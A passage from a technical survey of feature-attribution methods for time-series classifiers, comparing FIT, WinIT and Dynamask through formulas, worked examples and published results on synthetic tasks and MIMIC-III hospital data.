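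The generator is a recurrent network with a latent variable, a hidden random quantity that summarises the history. At each step it outputs a multivariate normal distribution for the new values, with a mean for every channel and a full covariance matrix that describes how the channels vary together. The covariance matrix lets the kept channel influence the draws for the others. For a kept channel k and a removed channel r, the standard formulas are

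mean of r = μᵣ + (σᵣₖ / σₖₖ) · (xₖ − μₖ), variance of r = σᵣᵣ − σᵣₖ² / σₖₖ.

Suppose the generator predicts a heart rate of 90 with a standard deviation of 10, and a blood pressure of 80 with a standard deviation of 8, with a correlation of −0.5 between them. The covariance is then −40. If the observed heart rate is 120, the expected blood pressure drops by (40/100) × 30 = 12, to 68, and its standard deviation shrinks to 6.9. FIT draws blood pressures from this narrower distribution.

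This keeps the completed series plausible, but it also makes FIT a form of observational removal, so FIT can give a positive score to a channel that the classifier ignores. Suppose the classifier uses only blood pressure, which fell to 68. Keeping the observed heart rate shifts the sampled blood pressures towards 68. The prediction then moves towards its current value, so the heart rate gets a positive score.

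The choice of generator makes a large difference. Tonekaboni and colleagues compared their conditional generator with two simple replacements, carrying the last value forward and using the mean, apparently on Switch-Feature, a synthetic task described below. FIT reached an AUPRC of 0.15 with the conditional generator but only 0.03 with either replacement. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper pointed out that a normal distribution is a poor model for yes-or-no channels, which are common in healthcare, and that a full covariance matrix becomes hard to estimate with many channels. The matrix has 378 distinct entries for 27 channels and 125,250 for 500.

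### Cost and groups of channels

Scoring every observation takes T × D × L runs of the classifier, where L is the number of samples per observation, plus one ordinary prediction per step. The submitted paper did not give L, and another reviewer asked for it. Leung and colleagues, whose WinIT also averages over generated values, used three samples and found that more did not help significantly. With L = 3, a record of 48 hours and 27 channels needs 3,888 runs. A recurrent classifier can start each run from its stored memory of the previous step, so each run processes only one new time step.

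Tonekaboni and colleagues measured how long each method took to score 200 records of that size. FIT took 353 seconds, or just under two seconds per patient, while augmented occlusion took 190 seconds and integrated gradients took 126. On series with 100 time steps but only three channels, FIT was faster than integrated gradients, taking 101 seconds compared with 295.

S can also be a group of channels, which helps when no single reading explains an alarm. For example, an alarm may need both a fever and a fast pulse. If both appear in the same hour and raise the output from 0.1 to 0.9, but either alone would raise it only to 0.15, each reading scores 0.359 and the pair scores the full 1.758. If instead either of two thermometers can set off the alarm, and both pass 39 °C in the same hour, each alone explains the whole change and gets the maximum score, whereas occlusion gives both zero.

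However, the analyst has to choose the groups. One reviewer noted that somebody without a group in mind would have to search all possible subsets, of which 27 channels have about 134 million. Tonekaboni and colleagues grouped the MIMIC-III channels by correlation and removed the highest-scoring observations of each group. The mortality classifier's AUC fell by between 0.004 and 0.011, and the largest fall, for a group of twelve channels, had a margin of ±0.015. The experiment therefore shows that groups can be scored but gives little evidence about whether the scores identify the right groups.

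### Published results on synthetic data

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on Spike, State and *Switch-Feature*, a version of State with three hidden states and smoother series. In State and Switch-Feature, they counted an observation as correct only if it belonged to the channel that sets the label and occurred at the moment the hidden state changed. They compared FIT with occlusion, integrated gradients and three widely used general methods. DeepLIFT passes contributions backwards through the network, relative to a reference input. GradSHAP uses gradients to approximate Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around one input. These are the AUPRC values.

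| Method | Spike | State | Switch-Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.866 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.932 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Occlusion | 0.894 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.671 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.520 | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| GradSHAP | 0.516 | 0.024 | 0.036 |
| LIME | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.034 |

FIT came third on Spike, behind both forms of occlusion, although it had the highest AUC, 0.968. Integrated gradients and the other gradient methods scored lower because they marked every spike in the first channel instead of only the first spike. Leung and colleagues later repeated the test, and augmented occlusion again scored higher than FIT, 0.944 to 0.803.

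On State, FIT's AUPRC was more than four times that of the next best method. Its AUC was 0.80, while the other methods scored between 0.48 and 0.57, close to random guessing. The gradient methods often found the right channel but kept marking it for as long as the state lasted. FIT's total change is near zero while the prediction is stable, so its scores concentrate at the moments of change. The test counted only those moments as correct. A test that counted every time step in a state would penalise FIT for this behaviour.

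A score of 0.171 is still low in absolute terms, and the generator may be part of the reason. When the hidden state switches, the second and third channels shift together, although only one of them sets the label in the new state. Either channel reveals the switch, so keeping the one that doesn't set the label still helps the generator produce suitable values for the one that does.

### Published results on hospital data

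Tonekaboni and colleagues ran two removal tests on MIMIC-III, using the mortality classifier and another that predicts treatments such as ventilation. One test removed the observations with scores in the top 5 per cent, and the other removed the 50 highest-scoring observations from each patient's record. The table gives the fall in AUC, where a larger fall is better.

| Method | Mortality, top 5% | Mortality, top 50 | Treatment, top 5% | Treatment, top 50 |
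|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.046 | 0.133 | 0.024 | 0.050 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.025 |
| Occlusion | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.022 | 0.058 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.066 |
| GradSHAP | 0.036 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.072 |
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.087 | 0.028 | 0.064 |

FIT's clearest success is the mortality test with 50 removals. In the other mortality test, its lead over DeepLIFT is only 0.001, well within the margins of error. In the two treatment tests, the gradient methods match FIT in one and beat it in the other, where only augmented occlusion does worse than FIT.

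The choice of patients probably helped FIT in its best result. For the tests with 50 removals, Tonekaboni and colleagues selected patients whose condition changed greatly, to ensure that the removed observations had significant scores. For mortality, this meant a change in risk of more than 0.85 within 48 hours. But large changes in prediction are also what FIT scores. When Leung and colleagues ran the mortality test on their own classifier, the AUC fell by 0.073 for FIT, 0.067 for occlusion and 0.066 for augmented occlusion, which are differences within the margins of error. FIT remained far ahead of integrated gradients, at 0.020.

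Tonekaboni and colleagues also checked that FIT's scores depend on what the classifier has learned. They gradually replaced the classifier's weights with random ones and compared the new rankings with the original. The new rankings became less similar to the original as more weights were replaced, as they should.

### New readings and old ones

Two later comparisons by largely the same team suggest that FIT ranks the newest readings well but does poorly when it has to rank all the readings in a longer window. Both used a classifier that predicts from MIMIC-III records whether a patient will deteriorate within 24 hours.

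In *DeltaSHAP*, Kim and colleagues ranked only the observations at the latest time step and removed the top quarter. Removing FIT's top quarter lowered the classifier's AUC slightly more than removing that of any of the other eight methods, including DeltaSHAP. They also measured the total change in the predictions as they removed observations one after another. On this measure, FIT scored slightly below integrated gradients and far below DeltaSHAP. Kim and colleagues call FIT's reliance on a generator impractical where staff need an explanation immediately. In their timings, though, FIT took three times as long as integrated gradients but was hundreds of times faster than augmented occlusion.

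*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) used each method to explain the change between two consecutive predictions in terms of every observation in the classifier's window, old and new. It then removed the 50 highest-ranked observations in turn and added up the resulting changes in the output. On the paper's scale, the total was 3.4 for FIT, 13.4 for integrated gradients and 13.1 for occlusion. Only LIME did worse, at 2.3. FIT was better at identifying unimportant observations. In one version of the test, which averaged each observation's scores over many predictions, removing the observations FIT ranked lowest changed the output less than removing those ranked lowest by any other method.

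These results are consistent with the definition of FIT, which compares the readings that arrive at the same time step and has no term for an earlier reading that starts to matter at that step.

### Why delay defeats the score

An observation can score no higher than the total change at the step when it arrives. If its effect comes later, that limit may be zero. Suppose that in the delayed version of Spike, the spike comes at step 20 and the label changes at step 22. Suppose also that the classifier has learned the rule, so it gives label 1 a probability of 0.01 up to step 21 and 0.99 from step 22.

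At step 20 the prediction has not moved, so the total change is zero and the spike cannot score above zero. At step 22 the total change is 4.50 nats, but by then the history contains the spike. The classifier still outputs 0.99 whichever channel FIT keeps and whatever values the generator draws for the other two. The unexplained change is therefore zero for every channel, and all three score 4.50.

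| Step | Prediction | Total change | Score of each channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, the spike | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 22, the label changes | 0.99 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The map highlights three ordinary readings and misses the cause, which is why FIT's AUPRC on this task is close to zero in the tests by Leung and colleagues. One could remove the false credit by instead measuring the total change from the average prediction at step 22 with all three new readings replaced by generated ones. That average is also 0.99, so every score at step 22 would fall to zero, but the spike would still get no credit.

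The reviewer who questioned the normal distribution also raised this problem, and observed that the hospital experiments largely avoid it by predicting outcomes up to 48 hours ahead. Such a classifier can raise the predicted risk as soon as a bad reading arrives, even if the harm comes much later. But this does not help when the prediction depends on a combination of readings from different times. In the reviewer's example, the output changes only if a channel equals 1 at two consecutive steps. The first 1 does not change the prediction, so it scores zero. The second 1 then gets all the credit, although the output would not have changed without the first.

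*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows the same kind of omission in forecasting. It applied FIT to simple formulas with two inputs, an earlier value and a later one that depends on it. FIT correctly gave the earlier value a score of 0.00 when the formula used only the later value, but it also gave 0.00 when the formula used both. A standard SHAP method gave the earlier value 0.42 in that case. Delay may not fully explain the omission, because WinIT, which Leung and colleagues designed for delayed effects, also gave the earlier value 0.00 when the formula used both.

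Gradual change causes a related problem, because KL divergence shrinks faster than the change it measures. If the risk rises from 0.2 to 0.9 in a single step, the total change is 1.146 nats. If it rises in seven steps of 0.1, the seven total changes add up to only 0.175 nats. A channel that fully explains the slow rise therefore receives less than a sixth of the credit it would get for the sudden one, spread over seven observations. As a result, a slow deterioration can rank below a brief fluctuation when all observations in the series are compared.

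Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and suggest extensions. To credit delayed effects, FIT would have to measure the change in prediction over a suitable delay, for example by grouping time steps into longer periods, and the generator would have to model several steps at once. They expect such a generator to help with trends too. For chronic diseases, they recommend explaining predictions made several steps ahead. The reviewer raised the paper's score in response but called the proposals "fairly limited and ad-hoc". For instance, grouping hours into six-hour periods would often place a cause and its effect in the same period, but FIT could no longer distinguish between the hours within that period.

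## Scoring effects that arrive later: WinIT

FIT misses delayed effects because it leaves the history unchanged. WinIT replaces a channel's values from an earlier step up to the time of the prediction and measures how much the prediction changes. It then repeats the measurement with the earliest of those observations left in place. The difference between the two results is that observation's importance score.

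### The score

Leung and colleagues compute the score of an observation at step a, in channel S, as follows.

1. Take a prediction at step b, which is either a itself or a later step. Remove S from a through b, keep all the other channels, and measure how far the prediction at b moves. Call this R(a, b).
2. Remove S only from a + 1 through b, so that the observation at a stays in place, and measure again. This is R(a + 1, b).
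3. Credit the observation with the difference, R(a, b) − R(a + 1, b).
4. Do the same for each prediction from step a to step a + N − 1, and average the N credits.

N is the window size. Near the end of a series, the average covers only the predictions that exist. For the prediction at step a, the second removal takes out nothing and has zero effect, so the credit is the effect of removing the current reading. With N = 1, WinIT is therefore feature occlusion with a generated replacement.

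Suppose a channel spikes at step 5, the label changes at step 7 and stays changed, and N is 10. For simplicity, this example counts only the change in the probability of label 1. The published score adds up the changes in both classes, which would double every number without changing the ranking.

| Prediction at step | Effect of removing step 5 onwards | Effect of removing step 6 onwards | Credit to the spike |
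|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 to 14, each | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

The spike gets a credit of 0.88 for eight of the ten predictions, so its score is 8 × 0.88 / 10 = 0.704, while its FIT score could not have been above zero.

### What the credits add up to

For one channel and one prediction, the credits inside the window add up to the effect of removing the channel from the whole window. Take the prediction at step 7, and suppose that removing step 7 alone changes the output by 0.01. The last three observations then get these credits:

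step 7: 0.01 − 0 = 0.01
step 6: 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01
step 5: 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88

The total is 0.90, the effect of removing all three. Every intermediate figure appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last terms survive. In general,

Σ [R(a, b) − R(a + 1, b)] = R(b − N + 1, b),

where a runs from b − N + 1 to b. The removals rely on random draws, but the sum is still exact, because the algorithm stores each R and uses the same estimate in both subtractions. The credits of different channels need not add up to anything, and the final averaging over predictions breaks the total even for a single channel.

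This property helps with gradual change, which FIT undervalues. When a risk climbs in small steps, WinIT compares the prediction at the top of the climb with what it would have been without the channel's recent values, so splitting the climb into more steps does not shrink the total. But the climb has to fit inside the window, and a generator that has learned to continue trends may restore part of the climb.

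### Why the later values go too

WinIT removes all of the channel's values from step a up to the prediction, rather than only the observation at step a. If the later values stayed, they would roughly reveal the missing one through serial dependence, and the replacement might also clash with them. With them removed, the credit measures what the observation added to the past, before the channel's later values were known.

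The credits therefore depend on chronological order. The first occurrence tends to get the credit when a signal repeats within a channel, but the second event gets it when the output needs two events in the same channel. In the earlier example, the classifier's output changes only if a channel equals 1 at two consecutive steps. Removing the second value alone changes the output, just as removing both does, so the first value's credit is close to zero. WinIT thus gives the same unsatisfactory result as FIT here, even though it was designed to capture delayed effects.

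FIT tests whether a channel is sufficient by keeping its new value and replacing the others, while WinIT tests whether it is necessary by replacing it and keeping the others. If an alarm needs both a fever and a fast pulse, WinIT gives each full credit, even if they occur hours apart within the window. If either of two thermometers can set off the alarm, WinIT gives both zero, as occlusion does. Removing a longer stretch of a channel handles redundancy within that channel but not between channels. An analyst who suspects that two channels duplicate each other can put both into S and remove them together.

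WinIT also drops FIT's comparison with the previous prediction. It compares the prediction at step b only with other versions of that prediction, so it can credit a reading that keeps a risk high as well as one that raises it.

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) classes WinIT as an unsigned method, meaning that it shows how much an observation matters but not whether it supports or opposes the prediction. WinIT's scores can still be negative, which is easy to misread. Suppose one reading raises a risk by 0.3 and the next reading in the same channel lowers it by 0.3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, while removing only the second changes it by 0.3. The first reading therefore scores 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and the second scores 0.3. The reading that raised the risk gets the negative score and falls to the bottom of the ranking, even though it was influential.

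### A generator that knows only the past

The replacement values come from a generator, a recurrent network trained to forecast one channel from the past values of all channels. To remove heart rate from hours 10 to 14, the generator takes everything up to hour 9 and draws a heart rate for each of the five hours. It does not use the other channels' values in hours 10 to 14, although the classifier still receives them.

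An earlier workshop paper, *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (Rooke, Smith and colleagues, 2021), also conditioned the generator's draws on the other channels' current values. The later, past-only version is simpler because it doesn't have to model how all the channels vary together, but it can produce combinations that rarely occur. In the earlier example, where a high heart rate lowered the expected blood pressure from 80 to 68, FIT's generator draws around 68. A past-only generator draws around 80, which is about 1.7 standard deviations too high for a patient with that heart rate. The mismatch can grow over a long window, as the forecasts drift back towards ordinary values while the other channels record a crisis.

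The simplification also makes a past-only generator better at showing that the classifier used the blood pressure. If the pressure really did fall to 68, FIT's generator would largely infer the fall in pressure from the heart rate, whereas WinIT's samples would leave it out. But a past-only generator is also more likely to produce out-of-distribution inputs.

Within a channel, WinIT has the opposite problem, because it can credit values that the classifier does not use. In the earlier autoregressive series, the classifier uses only the current value, 2.1, and outputs 0.988. If the two values before it are both 2.0, replacing the current value with draws from the generator lowers the average output to 0.902, an effect of 0.086. Replacing both the current and previous values lowers it to 0.802, an effect of 0.186. For this prediction, the current value gets a credit of 0.086, and the previous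 value, which the classifier does not use, gets the remaining 0.100.

The previous value gets credit only because it helps the generator forecast the current one. If the window covers ten steps and the value just before the window was 2.0, the ten credits add up to 0.60. The only reading the classifier uses gets 0.086 of that, and the nine it doesn't use share the rest. So the longer removal reveals more of the dependence but spreads the credit over earlier steps. Some credit can also go to the wrong channel. When the start of the removal moves from step a to step a + 1, the generator receives every channel's value at step a, but the score assigns the whole improvement to S.

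*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* reports a puzzling result for WinIT. In a two-input forecasting test, WinIT gave the earlier value a score of 0.00 even when the formula used both values. By the definition above, the score should be positive unless the earlier value's direct and indirect effects cancel, because removing both values should on average change the output more than removing only the later one. The zero probably reflects how the preprint adapted WinIT to such a small formula. The preprint recommends conditioning on all the remaining inputs, which would stop unused values from gaining credit but would also let a generator restore more of the information it is supposed to remove.

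### Does it matter how one measures the change?

The subtraction works with any measure of distance between predictions. The workshop version used KL divergence, as FIT does. Leung and colleagues compared KL divergence with Jensen–Shannon divergence and prediction difference in a removal test on MIMIC-III mortality.

| Measure in WinIT | AUC drop, top 5% | AUC drop, top 50 per patient |
|---|---|---|
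| Prediction difference | 0.078 | 0.076 |
| KL divergence | 0.076 | 0.072 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.075 | 0.072 |

WinIT uses prediction difference, but its lead over the other two versions is smaller than the margins of error of 0.006 to 0.008. All three versions beat the other methods compared. KL divergence is the most conspicuous part of FIT's formula, yet replacing it with plain subtraction of probabilities did not measurably worsen WinIT's results. It seems to matter far more what the method removes and which predictions it examines.

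The test is too coarse to show that the three measures give the same maps. It removes the top 50 observations together, so their order doesn't affect the result. It also covers only one two-class task. KL divergence can still reorder individual observations when a prediction is close to certain.

The choice between averaging and taking a maximum made a larger difference in the same test, where averaging gave an AUC drop of 0.076 for the top 50 and the maximum gave 0.063. The workshop version took the credit with the largest absolute value in the window, on the grounds that important contributions are rare and an average would dilute them. The later version averages the credits because an observation that affects many predictions is taken to matter more than one that affects a single prediction.

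### Spike, Delayed Spike and State

In Delayed Spike, the label changes two steps after the first spike in the first channel, and that spike is still the only correct attribution. FIT's AUPRC fell from 0.803 on Spike to 0.002 on Delayed Spike, while WinIT's fell only from 1.0 to 0.996. A series has an AUPRC of at most 0.25 when the true observation is not ranked first, so WinIT's average of 0.996 means it ranked the correct spike first in more than 99 per cent of the series.

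In the workshop paper, Rooke and colleagues also tested a one-step version, which replaces the chosen channel at the current step only. It did about as well as FIT on Spike, with an AUPRC of 0.844 against 0.852, but failed on Delayed Spike, as FIT did. Removing a channel instead of keeping it was therefore not enough, and the improvement came from looking at later predictions. The workshop version of WinIT scored 0.905 on Spike and 0.909 on Delayed Spike, with errors when several spikes came close together. The published version changed the generator, the distance and the averaging together, so comparing the two versions doesn't show which change brought the scores close to 1.

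Leung and colleagues note that Dynamask and the gradient methods also adapted to the delay. These methods can use the whole input behind a prediction, so they have the same access to a cause two steps back as to a current one. Integrated gradients still highlights later spikes as well, as it does on Spike.

On State, WinIT's advantage over FIT is much smaller, with an AUPRC of 0.26 against 0.23. Both score far higher than occlusion (0.027) and integrated gradients (0.022). The difference between WinIT and FIT is clearer in the average rank of the truly important observations, out of 600, which was 85 for WinIT, 116 for FIT and 285 for integrated gradients. Random ordering would give about 300. Dynamask's AUPRC of 0.278 is slightly higher than WinIT's, but Dynamask gives many observations identical scores, and joining the points of the precision–recall curve in a different way lowers its AUPRC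 to 0.038 while WinIT's stays at 0.26.

### Window size

A window shorter than the delay cannot capture the effect. Leung and colleagues varied N from 1 to 10 on Delayed Spike. Performance rose substantially up to N = 3, the smallest window that covers the current step and the two after it, and then levelled off. On MIMIC-III, where the true delays are unknown, performance also rose with N and then stabilised, and it was similar across a wide range of settings.

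The worked example shows how a larger window changes an individual score. In the second column, the label stays changed, as originally assumed. In the third column, the prediction changes at step 7 and returns to normal at step 8.

| N | Score if the change lasts | Score if it lasts one step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.293 | 0.293 |
| 10 | 0.704 | 0.088 |
| 20 | 0.792 | 0.044 |

A large window therefore favours causes with lasting effects. The labels in both spike tasks never change back, so neither task can show the harm from making N too large. An engineer looking for the cause of momentary false alarms would do better with a short window, or with the individual credits before averaging. Leung and colleagues leave choosing N automatically to future work.

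### Running cost

Run time grows in proportion to N. For the hospital record on which FIT needs 3,888 classifier runs, WinIT with N = 10 and the same three draws needs 35,235, about nine times as many, if each removal has its own run. The measured gap was smaller. With a window of 8, Rooke and colleagues timed WinIT at 449 seconds on Spike, FIT at 395 and the one-step version at 71. On Delayed Spike, WinIT took 455 seconds and FIT took 340. The calculations for different channels are independent, so a computer can run them in parallel.

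Training the generators may take longer than computing the scores. WinIT needs one generator for every channel, while FIT needs a single joint generator. According to the instructions Leung and colleagues published with their code, training for MIMIC-III takes about 36 hours for all channels and all five splits of the data. An analyst trains the generators once per dataset and can then explain any number of records, or any number of classifiers trained on the same channels.

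### Tests by other groups

*TimeSAE* (2026), which proposes a different explanation method, leaves FIT out of its experiments on the grounds that WinIT is stronger in results and in concept. Other groups' comparisons are less favourable to WinIT, though none of those described here repeats Delayed Spike, the test that produced WinIT's most striking result. Only the team that designed both the method and the test has reported that result.

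*TimeX++* tested WinIT on four synthetic tasks with planted patterns, using classifiers that give one label per series. These are the AUPRC values.

| Task | WinIT | Integrated gradients | Dynamask |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.507 | 0.752 | 0.220 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.457 | 0.576 | 0.442 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.281 | 0.330 | 0.314 |
| LowVar | 0.167 | 0.869 | 0.139 |

Integrated gradients scored higher than WinIT on every task, and five times as high on LowVar. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* reports the same WinIT figures for these tasks to three decimals, so it does not count as a second test. It adds results on electrocardiograms, where WinIT scored 0.305 and Dynamask 0.328. On four other synthetic datasets, Huang and colleagues found AUPRC values for WinIT between 0.14 and 0.17. Integrated gradients scored 0.147 to WinIT's 0.141 on one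 of these datasets, and 0.310 to 0.150 on another.

WinIT was designed to use successive predictions, but the classifiers in these tasks make only one prediction per series, so there is nothing to average over. To score every observation, the window has to stretch back to the first step, and for an early observation the generator then has to forecast nearly the whole series. The low figures are a good reason not to choose WinIT for such classifiers, but they are weaker evidence about how it performs on bedside scores that update every hour.

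WinIT performed best in its own team's removal tests on MIMIC-III, but Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. They trained five kinds of classifier on intensive-care data from MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV, to predict death, readmission and long stays from the first 48 hours of data. For all five classifiers, removing the observations that WinIT ranked highest changed the predictions less than removing those chosen by integrated gradients. On the paper's scale, WinIT scored 0.020 to 0.032, integrated gradients 0.031 to 0.067, and random rankings at most 0.007.

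Yeo and colleagues also checked whether highly ranked observations were clinically severe according to SOFA, a standard hospital score for organ failure. On this test, WinIT did better than integrated gradients for four of the five classifiers and better than every other method for two, with AUCs between 0.565 and 0.621. This is a modest success, since a random ranking scores about 0.50. The generator may explain the contrast. WinIT assigns importance to departures from a channel's expected course, and a doctor would often call such departures severe even when the classifier makes little use of them.

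## Fitting a mask to one series: Dynamask and its successors

FIT and WinIT compute each score in an attribution map separately, by replacing a fixed part of the series. Dynamask fits all the scores together, as the values of a mask over the whole series. It blurs the observations with low mask values and adjusts the mask until a small part of the series is enough to preserve the classifier's output.

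Crabbé and van der Schaar took the idea from computer vision, where researchers blur as much of a photograph as possible without changing its label. Searching for a set of observations helps when some of them duplicate each other. In the two-thermometer example, occlusion gives both readings a score of zero, but a mask that preserves the alarm has to keep one of them, although the choice of which is arbitrary.

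### Three kinds of blur

A mask value of 1 leaves an observation unchanged. As the mask value falls towards 0, an operator mixes in values from the same channel at neighbouring time steps. Crabbé and van der Schaar give three such operators.

- **Gaussian blur** takes a weighted average of the whole channel. The value at step s gets the weight exp(−(t − s)² / 2σ²), where σ = σₘₐₓ · (1 − m), so a lower mask value gives a wider blur.
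- **Moving average** gives m · x(t) + (1 − m) · μ(t), where μ(t) is the channel's average from step t − W to step t + W.
- **Past average** uses the same formula, but μ(t) covers only steps t − W to t. It suits classifiers that predict at every step.

The table shows what each operator replaces a reading of 5 with when the mask is 0 everywhere and the reading is far from either end of the series. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the three operators with σₘₐₓ = 1, W = 3 for the moving average and W = 6 for the past average, and the table uses the same settings.

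| Operator | Lone spike of 5 among zeros | Constant level of 5 | Trend rising by 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 1.99 | 5 | 5 |
| Moving average | 0.71 | 5 | 5 |
| Past average | 0.71 | 5 | 2 |

All three operators shrink the spike, but the Gaussian blur leaves 40 per cent of its height. A classifier that reacts to anything above 1.5 would still react to the blurred spike, so the mask would wrongly indicate that the spike was unimportant. None of the three changes a constant level, and the two symmetric ones also preserve a steady trend.

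Temporal smoothing can therefore miss the kind of evidence that serial dependence makes common. In the earlier example, a classifier responds to the average of ten readings, all of them 120. Blurring them gives 120 again, so the output stays the same even when all ten are masked. The deletion variant, which looks for the observations whose removal changes the output most, also misses these readings because blurring them never changes the output.

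A low mask value thus means that a local average can replace the observation, though the classifier may still depend on that observation. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (Martínez-Agüero, Marques and colleagues, 2024) interprets low values this way when it applies Dynamask with the past-average operator to a classifier that predicts drug-resistant infections in intensive care.

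A wider window hides slower patterns. Suppose a patient's lactate rises steadily from 2 to 6 over a 48-hour stay. Averaging over the whole stay replaces every reading with 4, so the rise disappears. But if the lactate is 6 throughout, its average over any window is also 6, so averaging can't hide it.

The choice of operator mattered little in the one published comparison. On 100 series from the State task, masks from different operators agreed on 80 to 85 per cent of the observations. But the printed probabilities for that version of State make each hidden state independent of the one before, so the data contain none of the slow patterns on which the operators would differ most.

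### The loss

Dynamask chooses the mask M that minimises a sum of three terms:

loss = error + λₐ · area penalty + λ꜀ · jump penalty.

For a classifier, the error is the cross-entropy between the original predictions and the predictions for the blurred series X̃:

error = −Σ f(X)(t, c) · ln f(X̃)(t, c),

with the sum running over every class c and every step t that has a prediction. The sum over steps lets Dynamask credit delayed effects without a window like WinIT's.

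The area penalty controls how much of the series the mask keeps. The user picks a fraction a, and Dynamask sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list in which the last fraction a are ones and the rest are zeros. Suppose there are five observations and a is 0.4. The target list is then (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). Sorted mask values of (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9) incur a penalty of

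0.1² + 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.47.

Sorting discards the positions, so this penalty determines how many observations the mask keeps but not which ones. It also pushes the mask values towards 0 and 1. If the blur has no effect on the output, as with the ten readings of 120, the penalty still makes the mask keep the requested fraction of observations, but their positions have nothing to do with the classifier.

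The jump penalty is the sum of |m(t + 1, d) − m(t, d)| over all channels and steps. A block of ten kept readings in the middle of a channel adds 2 to the penalty, while ten isolated readings add 20. The penalty therefore favours continuous stretches, which are easier to read, but it also penalises a true explanation made of scattered spikes. It is optional, and Crabbé and van der Schaar set its weight to zero in their rare-feature, rare-time and hospital experiments.

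The optimisation starts with every mask value at 0.5 and typically takes 1,000 gradient steps. The area penalty's weight begins at about 0.1 and grows a thousandfold. At first the error dominates and the mask values of useful observations rise. Later the area penalty outweighs the error and pushes the values towards 0 or 1.

To find the smallest sufficient fraction, an analyst fits a mask for each of several values of a and takes the smallest a whose error is below a threshold ε. Crabbé and van der Schaar call the result an *extremal mask*. The threshold has to be slightly above the entropy of the original prediction, because cross-entropy cannot fall below that value even when the mask preserves the prediction perfectly. In their State experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar give the threshold as 0.9 times the error of a mask that keeps everything. That mask already has the minimum error,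 so with the printed formula no mask could reach the threshold.

### Mask information and mask entropy

Two masks can be equally accurate and yet differ in how easy they are to read. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose two measures for any chosen set of observations:

information = −Σ ln(1 − m),
entropy = −Σ [ m · ln m + (1 − m) · ln(1 − m) ].

They compare two sets of ten observations. In one, three mask values are 0.9 and seven are 0. In the other, all ten are 0.5.

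| Mask values | Information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Three of 0.9, seven of 0 | 6.9 | 0.98 |
| Ten of 0.5 | 6.9 | 6.93 |

The two sets carry the same information, but the first clearly picks out three observations, while the second gives no reason to prefer any of them. Entropy is lower for the first set, and it is zero when every value is exactly 0 or 1.

Both measures depend only on the mask, so neither shows whether the mask is right. A mask with values near 0 or 1 has low entropy even if it marks the wrong observations. Information also grows without limit as a mask value approaches 1. A single value of 0.999 carries as much information as three values of 0.9, so the measure favors methods that push their scores toward 1.

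### The rare-feature and rare-time experiments

For their simplest tests, Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the neural network with a known formula. Each series has 50 channels and 50 time steps, and only 125 of the 2,500 observations matter. In the rare-feature test these are 25 steps of 5 channels, and in the rare-time test they are 5 steps of 25 channels. At each important step, the output is the sum of the squares of the important channels' current values, and at all other steps it is zero. The output is a number rather than a class, so the error term is the squared difference.

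| Test and method | AUP | AUR | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare feature: Dynamask | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.7 |
| Rare feature: occlusion | 1.00 | 0.14 | 11.0 |
| Rare feature: integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.14 | 11.1 |
| Rare time: Dynamask | 0.99 | 0.68 | 7.1 |
| Rare time: occlusion | 1.00 | 0.14 | 48.3 |
| Rare time: integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.14 | 48.7 |

Dynamask's AUR is four to five times as high as its rivals' because its scores have more contrast, as its much lower entropy confirms, not because it found more of the right observations. If occlusion replaces a value with zero, the output falls by exactly the square of that value, and replacing an unimportant observation changes nothing, so occlusion ranks every important observation above every unimportant one. Its AUR is low because AUR is the average rescaled score of the important observations, and the largest of 125 squared values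 is typically seven or eight times the average. A perfectly accurate map of contributions would therefore get an AUR of about 0.14, as occlusion did.

The range of mask sizes also helped Dynamask. Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted masks for 50 fractions from 0.001 to 0.05 and kept the one with the lowest error. The upper limit equals the true share of important observations, 125 out of 2,500. They justify this limit by showing that the error stops falling near 0.05, which an analyst could also check without knowing the true share.

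Neither test shows much about temporal dependence. The output at each step depends only on values at that step, so there are no delayed effects. Serial dependence is also weak, since the data-generating formula implies a correlation of only about 0.29 between successive values.

### Hospital records

On MIMIC-III mortality, Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted the masks with the deletion variant. They replaced each method's highest-ranked observations with the patient's average for that channel and measured the cross-entropy between the original and new predictions. Dynamask's selections changed the predictions most in the published curves.

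The test closely resembles what Dynamask optimised. The masks replaced observations with a moving average whose window extended 48 hours on either side, in records 48 hours long. If the average counts only hours within the record, it is the patient's average over the whole stay, which the test also used as its replacement. Dynamask should therefore do well on this test, because it searches for the observations whose replacement by that average harms the prediction most. The result shows that the search works, but it is weaker evidence that these observations would matter under another replacement.

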